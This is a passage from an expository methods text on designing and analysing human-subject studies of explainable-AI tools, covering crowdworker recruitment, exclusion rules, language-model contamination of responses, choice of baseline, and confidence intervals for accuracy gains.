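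*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% (77.0–82.6%) with the model's advice alone and 82.7% (80.3–85.0%) when explanations were added. Because the same people were tested both ways, the relevant figure is the average change per person, not the overlap between the two intervals. That change was 2.8 points (p = 0.013), which implies an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the phase with explanations always came second, practice may account for some of the improvement.

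A true gain of about 1 point could plausibly have produced both results. If individual changes varied as much in 2024 as in 2025, a p-value of 0.34 would correspond to an average change of just under 1 point.

### What realism costs

The three fraud analysts were the only ones available for that retailer's transactions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that they had to take time away from their daily work to participate. The researchers had too few analysts to split between conditions, so they randomly assigned transactions to conditions instead and ran the conditions one after another. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw. The irrelevant facts were among the last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Lack of practice could therefore explain part of the slowdown with SHAP.

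A realistic sample can also contain very few of the cases that matter. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 transactions include about 75 frauds. The first study used fewer transactions but had 100 or 150 frauds per condition. Even if every transaction had the same value, the margin of error for the difference in dollar regret between two conditions in the second study would be more than 2 percentage points, compared with a total regret of about 9%. The second study therefore cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm from explanations.

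Time also limits how many cases each person can assess. Each clinician in the JAMA study made 27 assessments, six of them for the baseline. These are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of people, but too few to learn much about any one of them.

The right answer may itself be uncertain. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* used the combined judgment of six or more physicians as the right answer for whether each chest X-ray showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Individual physicians were 80.8% accurate by this standard, so they differed from the combined judgment on almost one X-ray in five.

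Wrong reference answers make a tool's benefit look smaller. If a fraction *e* of the answers to a yes-or-no question is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% wrong answers, a true gain of 5 points is measured as 4 points.

In fraud review, it becomes clear whether a transaction was fraudulent only later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. If an analyst blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, and the truth may never be known. Experimenters can avoid the wait by using past transactions with known outcomes, but the analysts then know that no money is at stake. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues in an interview that the experiment was much less stressful than real reviewing. At least some of the analysts also seem to have checked the explanations against the data more carefully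 than they would at work, which may have slowed them down.

A study can recruit professionals and still test them under unrealistic conditions. Radiographers and students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) viewed images on their own devices, one at a time, and could not go back to an earlier image until the end of an examination. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected, possibly in part because radiographers in a clinic have better screens and consult all the images together.

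### Small and realistic or large and simplified

The argument against simplified tasks is that success on them may not carry over to real decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted a model's output did not show how well explanations would help them with a real decision. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only measure performance on the simplified task more precisely.

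But because simplified studies are cheap, Chen and Talwalkar recommend using them to choose which tools to test on professionals. They did this for conference organizers who match submitted papers to reviewers, by giving a simpler matching task to people who were not organizers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but made their decisions worse. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, improved decisions. Chen and Talwalkar also trained models to make the fraud decision from the same information the analysts saw. If an explanation doesn't improve a model's decisions, it may contain little useful information, although a person might still use it differently.

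Which kind of study is better depends on the decision it informs. A retailer choosing whether to show explanations to its own three analysts should trust the realistic study more, since those analysts are the people who would use them and a slowdown of 15 seconds per transaction would also affect their daily work. A developer who wants to know whether a new heatmap beats an old one by 3 points cannot learn this from 75 frauds and three people. A large simplified study is more useful for that question, provided participants see a plausible mix of cases and the score penalizes mistakes that would be expensive at work.

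## Running a crowdsourced study and deciding whose answers count

Large simplified studies usually recruit participants online, where the experimenter can't see who is answering or how carefully. The instructions have to make the task clear to strangers, and the experimenter has to decide which answers to count. That decision alone can change the measured accuracy gain by several percentage points.

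### Recruiting and paying participants

The experimenter first chooses a platform and decides who may take part. For the occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers from six English-speaking countries, so that most would understand the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers whose first language was English.

Eligibility questions work badly if participants can guess which answers qualify. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that shows beginners what a language model computes at each layer, and sought participants with no formal background in AI. People earned $12 if they qualified and finished, and $0.14 if they didn't qualify. Four participants repeatedly resubmitted the opening questionnaire, changing their answers about their background until they qualified. Asking about background in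 a separate, earlier survey makes this harder, because people don't yet know which answer leads to the better-paid study.

Crowdworkers receive a fixed fee, so their hourly pay depends on how long the task takes. Zimmermann and colleagues aimed for $15 an hour and used pilots to estimate the duration. They paid $0.70 in the condition without reference images and $1.95 in the others. The participants they kept took an average of 3.5 and 6.6 minutes, respectively, and so earned about $12 and $17.70 an hour. If the task takes longer than expected, an experimenter can make up the difference with a bonus.

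Zimmermann and colleagues also paid everyone who completed the task, including people whose answers they rejected. This is fairer to workers who tried and failed, and it lets researchers set strict rules without costing anyone their pay. They spent $1,989.06 in total, including the pilots and a repeat of the earlier laboratory experiment. The 250 people whose answers counted in the occlusion study received $425 of it.

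### Instructions, practice and random assignment

Crowdworkers don't need to know what a unit or an activation is. Zimmermann and colleagues told them that a machine "favors" certain images and asked which of two images it would favor more. They explained the task over sixteen instruction screens, using the example of a bird and a dog. Nguyen and colleagues introduced their classifier as a robot called Sam and asked participants whether they agreed with Sam's guess.

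Participants in the occlusion study then practiced on blocks of four easy trials and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The 18 main trials gave no feedback, because feedback would have kept teaching participants while the researchers were measuring their performance. The researchers also hid three check questions among the main trials, each so easy that anyone paying attention should get it right.

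The researchers randomized the order of the trials for each participant but used the same set of orders in every condition, so that fatigue and practice would affect all conditions alike. They also randomized the side on which the correct answer appeared. After each trial, participants had to click a button in the middle of the screen, which returned the mouse to a neutral position.

Researchers should also assign each person to a condition at random. The groups are then alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a difference in accuracy beyond what chance would produce must come from the conditions. The conditions should run at the same time, because workers online on Monday morning may differ from those online on Saturday night.

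The payments in the occlusion study may have weakened this protection. Mechanical Turk shows workers the payment before they accept an assignment, so the researchers probably advertised the $0.70 condition separately from the $1.95 ones. Workers who choose a short task for $0.70 may differ from those who choose a longer one for $1.95. Offering the same amount for every condition and paying the rest as a bonus would avoid this problem.

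### The exclusion rules of the occlusion study

Zimmermann and colleagues set five exclusion rules before they collected any data, and a participant had to satisfy all five. Researchers who choose the rules afterwards can try several and settle, even unintentionally, on the one that gives the most pleasing result.

| Rule | With reference images | Without reference images | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
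| Practice | all four trials in a block right, within five attempts | not required | people who don't grasp the task quickly |
| Check questions | at least two of three right | same | people who are inattentive or have misunderstood |
| Answer variety | at least one click on each side | same | people who always click on the same side |
| Reading time | at least 20 seconds on the instructions | at least 15 seconds | people who skip the instructions |
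| Total time | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds | people who rush, take a break or are very slow |

Each exclusion rule narrows the population that the results describe. After all five are applied, the accuracy figures describe only crowdworkers who read the instructions, work at a normal pace and can solve easy versions of the task. That may be the right population for judging what a tool can do at its best, but the figures will overstate how well the tool works for everyone who might use it.

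The practice rule could not apply to the group without reference images, since nothing on their screens showed what the machine responded to most strongly. For the same reason, the researchers had to change this group's check questions, replacing the wrong option with an image made for a different unit, which made the right option obvious.

As a result, careless people could get through more easily in this group. Random clicking gives a 50% chance of getting at least two of the three check questions right. It gives a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four practice trials in a block right, which rises to about 28% over five attempts. A random clicker would therefore get through about 14% of the time with reference images and 50% of the time without them.

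Random clickers alone are unlikely to explain the tool's gain of 7 points over no references. If one in ten people who started the study had clicked at random, they would make up about 5% of the participants kept in the group without references and 1.5% of those kept in the groups with them. This would change the gain by less than half a point. People who tried hard but found the task difficult are a greater concern, because the practice rule could remove them from the groups with references but not from the group without. The groups with references may also have had more training, since anyone who failed a practice block had to do another.

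Identical rules can affect groups differently. Everyone had the same upper limit of 900 seconds, but participants with reference images took almost twice as long on average, so slow workers in that group were more likely to exceed it. This is less of a concern when comparing feature visualizations with photographs, because both groups had the same rules and a similar task.

### How exclusions create or hide a gain

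Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to work with a tool and 100 to work without it. In each group, 50 people are good at the task and get 70% right, and the other 50 can only guess and get 50% right. The tool has no effect on accuracy, so both groups average 60%. Now suppose that only the tool group has to pass a practice test, and that 25 of its guessers fail. The remaining 75 people average 63.3%, so the tool appears to add 3.3 points.

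Excluding people who fail check questions can also hide a real gain. Suppose the tool adds 4 points for everyone, but the check questions are harder without it, so 25 weaker people drop out of the group working without the tool. That group's average rises, and the measured gain falls below 4 points.

| Situation | Without the tool | With the tool | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless tool, everyone counted | 60% | 60% | 0 |
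| Useless tool, 25 weaker people removed from the tool group | 60% | 63.3% | 3.3 points |
| Tool adds 4 points, everyone counted | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Tool adds 4 points, 25 weaker people removed from the other group | 63.3% | 64% | 0.7 points |

The exclusions undo the similarity between groups that random assignment created. Recruiting replacements until both groups have 100 people doesn't help, because the replacements have to pass the same test, and the equal group sizes make the problem harder to see. It is better to test attention and comprehension before assignment, with questions that don't involve the tool, so that anyone who fails leaves the study before being assigned to a group.

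A within-participant design also protects against this, because excluding someone removes their answers from every condition at once. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked 600 crowdworkers whether recommendations for imaginary aliens followed from a set of written rules. Each person saw both simpler and more complicated sets of rules. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452. They acknowledge that this may have inflated overall accuracy. It could not have biased the comparison by leaving different people in each condition, because everyone saw both kinds of rules, but it may have made differences in accuracy harder to detect. Complexity had little effect on accuracy, and the researchers suggest that one reason is that they had already removed people who made many mistakes.

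### Perfect scores on ten check questions

Nguyen and colleagues used a much stricter filter. Each participant answered 40 questions, including 10 hidden checks on images where the classifier's label was clearly right or clearly wrong. The researchers kept only people who got all 10 checks right for everyday images, or at least 8 for dog breeds.

Requiring either a perfect score on the 10 easy questions or at least 8 correct answers removes nearly all random clickers. About 0.1% of them would get all 10 right, and about 5% would get at least 8. But requiring a perfect score also removes many careful people. Someone who gets each easy question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of a perfect score, compared with a 99% chance of getting at least 8 right.

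The rule for crowdworkers was so demanding that two of the 11 machine-learning experts in the same study would have failed it. On the check questions, the five experts with GradCAM heatmaps averaged 9.80 and the six with training images averaged 9.83, which means one mistake in each group. The researchers kept both experts who made mistakes, so the finding that experts did no better than lay people compares all the experts with a selected group of careful lay people.

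Participants answered the check questions after the researchers had assigned them an explanation, so the explanation could affect who passed. If a heatmap persuades people to accept an obviously wrong label, those people fail the checks and are excluded, which makes the heatmap look less harmful than it is. The similar sizes of the final groups don't show that the checks removed the same share of each group. Nguyen and colleagues collected a little over 466 complete submissions, including two small pilots, and used 320 in the main analysis. At most about 31% of submissions failed the checks, and the true share is lower because some of the unused submissions were pilots.

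### The PatchLens exclusions

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool, by giving participants 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. They excluded six of the 67 people who finished, four of the 36 who used PatchLens and two of the 31 who used Transformer Explainer. Four of the six were the people who had changed their answers to qualify, one had received two different assignments, and one had completed the final survey in under five minutes.

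| Participants counted | PatchLens users | Transformer Explainer users | PatchLens score minus Transformer Explainer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exclusions | 32 | 29 | −1.22 questions |
| Everyone who finished | 36 | 31 | −0.54 questions |

Excluding six participants more than doubled PatchLens's accuracy deficit, adding about 5 percentage points. The difference between the tools isn't statistically significant with or without these participants, so the study doesn't show which tool teaches better. To change the deficit this much, the four excluded PatchLens users must have averaged at least 8.5 right answers, compared with 7.44 for those who stayed. Three of the four had misreported their background, so they may have known more about AI. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of beginners, even though it happened to widen the gap.

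The exclusion for speed is more questionable because the final survey contained the 13 questions. Someone who finishes that survey quickly may have guessed, and guessing lowers scores, so a minimum time there partly selects people by their result. The rule excluded only one person. If that person had guessed on every question, excluding them would have raised the average for Transformer Explainer by about 0.2 questions. A minimum time on the instructions or the opening survey would catch many of the same people without depending on how they handled the 13 questions.

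Lincroft and colleagues reported their result with and without the exclusions, as every study should. Readers also need to know how many people each rule excluded in each condition. If the two results agree, the exclusions hardly matter. If they differ, the result that counts everyone is the fairer comparison of the tools, while the filtered result gives a better idea of what attentive people can achieve. However, counting everyone has a drawback when some of the answers don't come from people.

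### Answers written by language models

The occlusion study took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Participants can now ask a chatbot for answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes uses ranging from having the instructions translated to handing a whole study to an agent, a program that reads the screen and clicks through the pages without supervision.

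The most direct measurement of how often crowdworkers use AI in their answers comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to the workers' 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

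Workers' own reports of AI use are less reliable. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those who answered a direct question said they had used AI on a study at least once, and an anonymous method gave an estimate of 14%. But 68% of the 408 observed workers had done so. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if the observed workers are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers have used it on a study. The figure of 1% of submissions may also be too low, because most of the 408 used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not have.

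Rates of language model use can be far higher on other platforms and tasks. In a series of surveys with 250 participants in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but the difference between the platforms is large. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced the use of language models but did not necessarily improve the quality of the answers.

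Fully automated respondents still seem to be rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, and Xu and Malkin found none. But AI agents can pass some attention checks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. A written instruction or an obvious question about a still picture is probably easier for agents to pass, so passing one is weaker evidence of a human participant than it was in 2021.

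Platforms do little about ordinary chatbot use in studies like these. Prolific offers a detector for machine-written text, but it covers only open-ended questions. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kinds of answers most tests of interpretability tools collect. Workers also risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

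A few workers cause most of the problem, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track each worker's record across studies. Individual researchers can record keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin suggest, and include instructions that only a machine would detect or follow. These methods also produce false alarms, so researchers need to report the resulting exclusions as they would any others.

### Random answers and machine answers have different effects

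Random answers make a gain look smaller. If a share *r* of the participants in each group answers at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − *r*, because the tool doesn't help those participants. With 20% random answers in both groups, a true gain of 7 points is measured as 5.6. Random answers cannot make a useless tool look useful as long as they are equally common in both groups.

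Machine-generated answers can raise or lower the measured gain. Suppose people get 60% right without a tool and 65% with it, while a chatbot gets 90% right either way. If 10% of participants in each group use the chatbot, the gain falls from 5 points to 4.5, much as it would with random answers. But participants without the tool may be more tempted to use the chatbot. If 15% of them do, compared with 5% of the tool group, the groups score 64.5% and 66.3%, and the gain falls to less than 2 points.

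The tool may also improve the chatbot's accuracy far more than people's. A text description of a neuron is easy to paste into a chat window, and a language model may be very good at applying it. If the descriptions raise people's accuracy by 3 points and the chatbot's by 30, a study in which 10% of participants use the chatbot will measure a gain of 5.7 points, of which 3 come from the chatbot rather than from human understanding.

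Simulations in other fields also show that machine answers can shrink or inflate results. Sehgal and colleagues cite one in which machine answers from 10% of participants reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which a 4.4% rate of machine answers inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. A 2.3-point error would be serious for many of the accuracy gains in this field. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues measured on Prolific, the error would usually be much smaller.

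### Language models as simulated participants

When researchers deliberately replace participants with language models, the results are useful only if the models respond to explanations as people do. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five published studies to 14 models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as the human participants.

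They compare rankings because the models' scores often differ from people's. A model that overrates every explanation by 10 points still puts them in the right order. It can put two explanations in the wrong order only if its errors on them differ by more than their true scores do. In one of the human studies, which taught people to predict blood alcohol levels, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A model that overrated the causal explanations by 3 points relative to the counterfactual ones would reverse the top two.

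Simulated participants are therefore least reliable for the small gains that are hardest to measure in people. In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a classifier with one of three dashboards. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five of them. A random ranking of three items has a 50% chance of a positive correlation, so about seven of the 14 would be expected to show one by chance.

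Kenny and colleagues also treated the human rankings as fixed, so their intervals reflect variation in the models' answers but not possible errors in the original study's ranking of the explanations. When people's scores differ by only 2 points, a model's ranking may be correct even if it differs from the published one.

When a model stands in for human participants, its training data may already include what they are supposed to learn. The formula for blood alcohol is widely published, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the original material with invented data and unnamed variables. This kept the models from relying on memorized material, but it also meant that the models' test differed from the one people took.

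The match can be poor on other tasks. Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, presents them as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. Kenny and colleagues likewise expect their method to complement user testing, not replace it. A simulated run can help researchers discard an explanation that carries no usable information, or find a confusing instruction before 200 people read it, but they still have to test a tool on people to show that it improves human accuracy by 3 points.

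## Choosing and measuring the baseline

Once researchers have decided whose answers count, they know how accurate people are with the tool, but the accuracy gain also depends on the baseline they subtract. In the occlusion study, participants with feature visualizations were right 67% of the time, which can be a gain of 17 points or no gain, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Question | Accuracy in the occlusion study | Gain |
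|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Do people have any usable information? | 50% | 17 points |
| People without the tool | Does the tool add to what people can see and already know? | 60% | 7 points |
| A simple rule | Could a shortcut that ignores the model do as well? | 63% | 4 points |
| A cheaper tool | Is the tool worth the extra trouble? | 66–67% | 0–1 point |
| An uninformative explanation | Does it matter what the explanation shows? | not tested | |
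| The model alone | Is it worth involving a person? | does not apply | |
| The model's answer and confidence | Does the explanation add to the model's advice? | does not apply | |

The last two matter only when people use a model's advice to make a decision, which participants in the occlusion study did not do. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compare an explanation with no explanation. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't rule out several other reasons for a gain.

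### Shortcuts in the occlusion task

Participants without reference images scored 10 points above chance because the photograph alone contains clues. The photograph is one of the images that activate the unit most, so picking the copy that still shows the more interesting part will be right more than half the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well four such strategies would do. Choosing the copy whose main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy in which the covered patch varies less, since covering plain sky should change little. Choosing the copy whose square is farther from the center did less well, as did choosing the copy whose covered part would attract less attention, according to a program that predicts where people look. Participants' answers agreed most with the attention strategy and least with the center strategy, so many participants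 may have gone by what caught their eye.

The 63% for the object rule depends on how the researchers' answers are combined. Three of the researchers marked which square covered more of the main object, and in 58 of the 180 trials they disagreed or could not clearly identify one. A random choice replaced the unclear answers. Averaging the three researchers' scores gives 63%, but taking their majority vote gives 70%, which is higher than participants scored in any condition. On the 122 trials with a clear object, the majority vote must have been right about 80% of the time.

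The photographs alone are enough to score 70%, so the 67% that people reached with feature visualizations doesn't prove that they learned anything about a particular unit. The synthetic images may only have taught them that the machine tends to favor objects. Participants without references could have followed the same rule, but nothing on their screens suggested it. Comparing answers trial by trial would help, because people who understand the unit should also be right on trials where the rule is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues could not do this for the object rule because so many of its answers were random.

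Researchers can evaluate a rule with almost no effort before they recruit anyone. If the rule works well, they can choose the trials so that it is right exactly half the time, and any score above 50% must then come from something other than the rule.

### Explanations without information

People may also do better with an explanation because it makes them look longer or take the task more seriously, regardless of its content. Researchers can test for this with a placebo, an explanation that looks real but contains no information about the model, like the random and irrelevant facts in the second fraud study.

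*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) ran both kinds of comparison with crowdworkers. Participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new images. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw any during the test, so the heatmaps could not give away the answers. In the control condition, a program that did not use the classifier produced heatmaps marking whatever stands out in a picture. Each condition had 30 people per dataset. The table shows averages over three sessions.

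| Images | No heatmap | Uninformative heatmap | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| Everyday images, half of them misclassified | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% |

On huskies and wolves, people with GradCAM did 21 points better than people with no heatmap and 24 points better than people with the uninformative one, so the mere presence of a heatmap can't explain the gain. On everyday images, people with GradCAM did 6 points worse than people with no heatmap but only 2 points worse than people with the uninformative one. Perhaps any heatmap distracts people from such images, though with 30 people per group these smaller differences could be chance.

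It is hard to make an explanation that is uninformative without misleading people. The classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so a baseline map that marks the animal points people to the wrong place. This may lower their accuracy and make the real heatmap look more useful than it is. If a classifier relies on the main object instead, a baseline map that marks the object is partly right, which can make the real heatmap look less useful than it is.

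One solution is to show people a real explanation of a different item, with the same style and level of detail as the right one. In the occlusion study, a group that saw another unit's reference images would have shown how much of the 7 points comes from knowing about the right unit.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included a placebo in *Quality Without Usefulness*, a study of written explanations for energy forecasts. The real explanations did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks but raised their stated confidence, which the researchers traced to the presence of text rather than its content. The readers were language models, so the result may not hold for people.

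A control can also be partly informative, like the partly correct heatmaps in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Comparing several levels of correctness shows how much error people can tolerate, which a single useless explanation cannot show.

### The model's advice without an explanation

When people decide with a model's help, they usually see its explanation together with its answer. If researchers compare people who get both with people who get neither, they credit the explanation with the effect of the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time when they first answered alone and 49.8% of the time after they saw the model's answer. The explanation that followed made them more confident but no more accurate. If the study had not measured accuracy between the answer and the explanation, the explanation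 would have seemed to add about 13 points.

Those participants also did far worse than the model, which had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was as accurate on the experiment's questions, anyone who cares only about accuracy should let the model answer alone.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, separated the effects of showing a classifier's predictions and showing its explanations in one experiment. Crowdworkers read comments from Wikipedia discussions and estimated what share of other readers had found each one toxic, choosing among four ranges. They saw the classifier's prediction, highlights on the words it identified as toxic, both, or neither, with 80 people in each group.

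| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.4% | 51.4% |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 52.4% |

None of the differences is significant. The classifier alone was right on 37.5% of these comments. People who used it beat it by 15 points, but people without any help did at least as well. Carton and colleagues point out that a team is only worth forming if it beats both the person and the model, and this one beat only the model. They also tried simpler highlights, based on a list of words that always count as toxic. People who saw the prediction with these highlights were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as with the more elaborate ones.

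Nguyen and colleagues had no group that worked without the classifier's label, because the task was to judge that label. Their baseline for the model alone accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is at least 55% and otherwise rejects it. They chose 55% because it worked best as a threshold. Accepting every label would be right about 73% of the time.

| Everyday photographs in their usual mix | Correct decisions |
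|---|---|
| Model alone | 80.79% |
| People with the label and confidence score | 84.79% |
| People who also saw a salient-object map | about 87% |
| People who also saw a GradCAM heatmap | 88.77% |

People with GradCAM beat the model by 8 points, but people who saw only the confidence score had half of that lead. The salient-object map serves as the control because it ignores the classifier. It produced about half of GradCAM's gain over the confidence score alone, which leaves about 2 points attributable to information about this particular classifier. The map's score here is calculated from the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report for different kinds of photograph.

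### How the mix of items changes the gain

Averaged over all the photographs in the study, people with GradCAM were barely more accurate than people without it (72.6% against 72.4%). Counting only the ordinary photographs, weighted to match their usual mix, raises the gain to 4 points for the same people in the same experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how people deal with a classifier's mistakes, so they showed participants far more mistakes than people would normally see. They sorted ordinary photographs into six groups, by whether the classifier was right and whether the photograph was easy, medium or hard, and drew 50 from each. A photograph was easy if the classifier was right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%. It was hard if the classifier was right with less than 30% confidence or wrong with at least 80%, and medium if the confidence was between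 40% and 60%. They also added 150 adversarial images, all of which the classifier mislabeled.

To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, they averaged people's accuracy across the six groups, weighting each group by its share of the original photographs. The estimate excludes adversarial images because they have no natural frequency. The shares in the table are calculated from the group sizes and overall scores in the paper.

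| Photographs | Share | Confidence only | GradCAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, label right | 68% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 5.8 |
| Easy, label wrong | 7% | 78.6% | 77.6% | −1.1 |
| Medium, label right | 8% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 1.6 |
| Medium, label wrong | 9% | 59.2% | 60.4% | 1.2 |
| Hard, label right | 2% | 75.5% | 78.8% | 3.3 |
| Hard, label wrong | 6% | 43.2% | 40.2% | −3.0 |

GradCAM's gain is 1.3 points if all six groups count equally and 4.0 points if they are weighted by their usual shares. Of those 4.0 points, 3.9 come from the first row, which covers the photographs on which people need the least help because the classifier is both right and confident.

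The reweighted gain therefore depends on very few answers. The percentages in the first row fit 95 right answers out of 103 without a heatmap and 99 out of 101 with GradCAM, which means eight mistakes without a heatmap and two with GradCAM. About a sixth of the answers to ordinary photographs carry two thirds of the weight. Even if all answers were independent, the margin of error for the gain would be about 4.4 points, so the data are compatible with no gain. With photographs in their usual proportions, the same number of answers would have given a margin of about 3.4 points, but fewer than a quarter of the labels would have been wrong, so the study would have shown less about whether people notice mistakes.

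Reweighting can reverse a result. On the full set of dog photographs, people who saw three similar training images did 4.5 points worse than people who saw only the confidence score. After reweighting to the usual shares, they did about 6 points better, at 82.9% against roughly 76%. They were much more willing to accept a label, and about 70% of ordinary dog photographs are labelled correctly and with high confidence.

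Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A company that wants to know how many decisions its staff will get right should test them on the usual mix of right and wrong labels. Someone who hopes that an explanation will expose the model's mistakes should look at right and wrong labels separately. On everyday photographs, GradCAM raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.1% when the label was right and lowered it from 60.8% to 59.4% when it was wrong. GradCAM probably made people slightly more likely to agree with the model rather than better at spotting its mistakes, and agreeing more often raises overall accuracy when most labels are right.

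In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether a program had aligned medical images correctly. The researchers tested a balanced set of cases and weighted the results by how often each kind of case occurs. Weighted accuracy was 54.7% without the model's advice, about 71% with it, and 68.1% with advice and an explanation. Explanations helped with some kinds of model error, but those errors were too rare to improve weighted accuracy.

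The mix also determines the model's measured accuracy. Carton and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of ordinary comments. For their experiment, they picked comments on which it was right only half the time, and its accuracy fell to 37.5% when 54 people relabeled each comment. They chose these comments because, if a model is much better than people, an explanation can raise people's accuracy simply by persuading them to agree with the model. Bansal and colleagues, whose data *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzes, used reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their comparison group saw the model's prediction and confidence without an explanation.

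### Why the baseline belongs in the same study

Because the mix of items matters so much, the tool and the baseline need to be tested on the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with the model alone does not quite meet this condition. Their estimates for people exclude photographs on which the classifier's confidence was between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model's figure of 80.79% includes these photographs, and the rule does worse on them than on the rest.

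On the photographs that the estimates for people cover, the rule is by definition right on every easy one and wrong on every hard one. Its published accuracy at different thresholds implies that it is right on about 56% of the medium ones. Easy photographs make up 75.2% of the total and medium ones 17.3%, so the rule's overall accuracy is 75.2 + 0.56 × 17.3, or about 84.8%, the same as that of people with the confidence score. On the same photographs, therefore, people without a heatmap did not beat the model, and people with GradCAM beat it by 4 points instead of 8. For dogs, the same calculation raises the model's score from 81.1% to about 85%, higher than any group of people, including those with training images.

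A baseline's accuracy can change from one study to the next, even with the same items and the same tool. Sixt and colleagues tested their simple baseline, the sorted grid of images, in two studies. The 43 people who used it in the first study scored 73.4%, and the 71 who used it in the second scored 80.8%. People given counterfactual images in the second study scored 84.5%, a gain of 3.7 points. If the researchers had saved money by reusing the first study's baseline result, the gain would have been 11.1 points, mostly because of the change of participants. People recruited at another time may differ in skill or motivation, and small groups also differ by chance.

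Any error in the baseline shifts the estimated gain by the same amount. If the baseline group scores 3 points too low, the tool looks 3 points better than it is, however precisely the researchers measured the scores of people using it. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the budget covers 110 people. The margin of error for the gain is about 8 points if 100 people use the tool and 10 don't, but less than 5 points with 55 in each group.

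When several tools share one baseline, an error in that baseline shifts all their gains in the same direction. In the occlusion study, the groups shown each of the four kinds of reference image scored 6 or 7 points above the same baseline group of 50 people, who saw no references. If the baseline group had scored 62%, all four gains would have been 2 points smaller. The agreement between the four is therefore weaker evidence of a gain than it seems. When groups share a baseline like this, it makes sense to put more people in the baseline group than in any of the others.

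The baseline group should also go through the same procedure as the other groups. This was not the case in the occlusion study, where the group without references had no practice test to pass and was paid less.

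## Putting a confidence interval on an accuracy gain

A baseline group's accuracy is only an estimate, even if the group follows the same procedure, because other people would have scored a little differently. An accuracy gain therefore contains the random error of both groups. In the occlusion study, feature visualizations raised accuracy by 7 points over no references. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 3 to 11 points if only the answers vary by chance, but from about 0 to 14 points under a plausible assumption about how much the gain differs between units.

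### One accuracy

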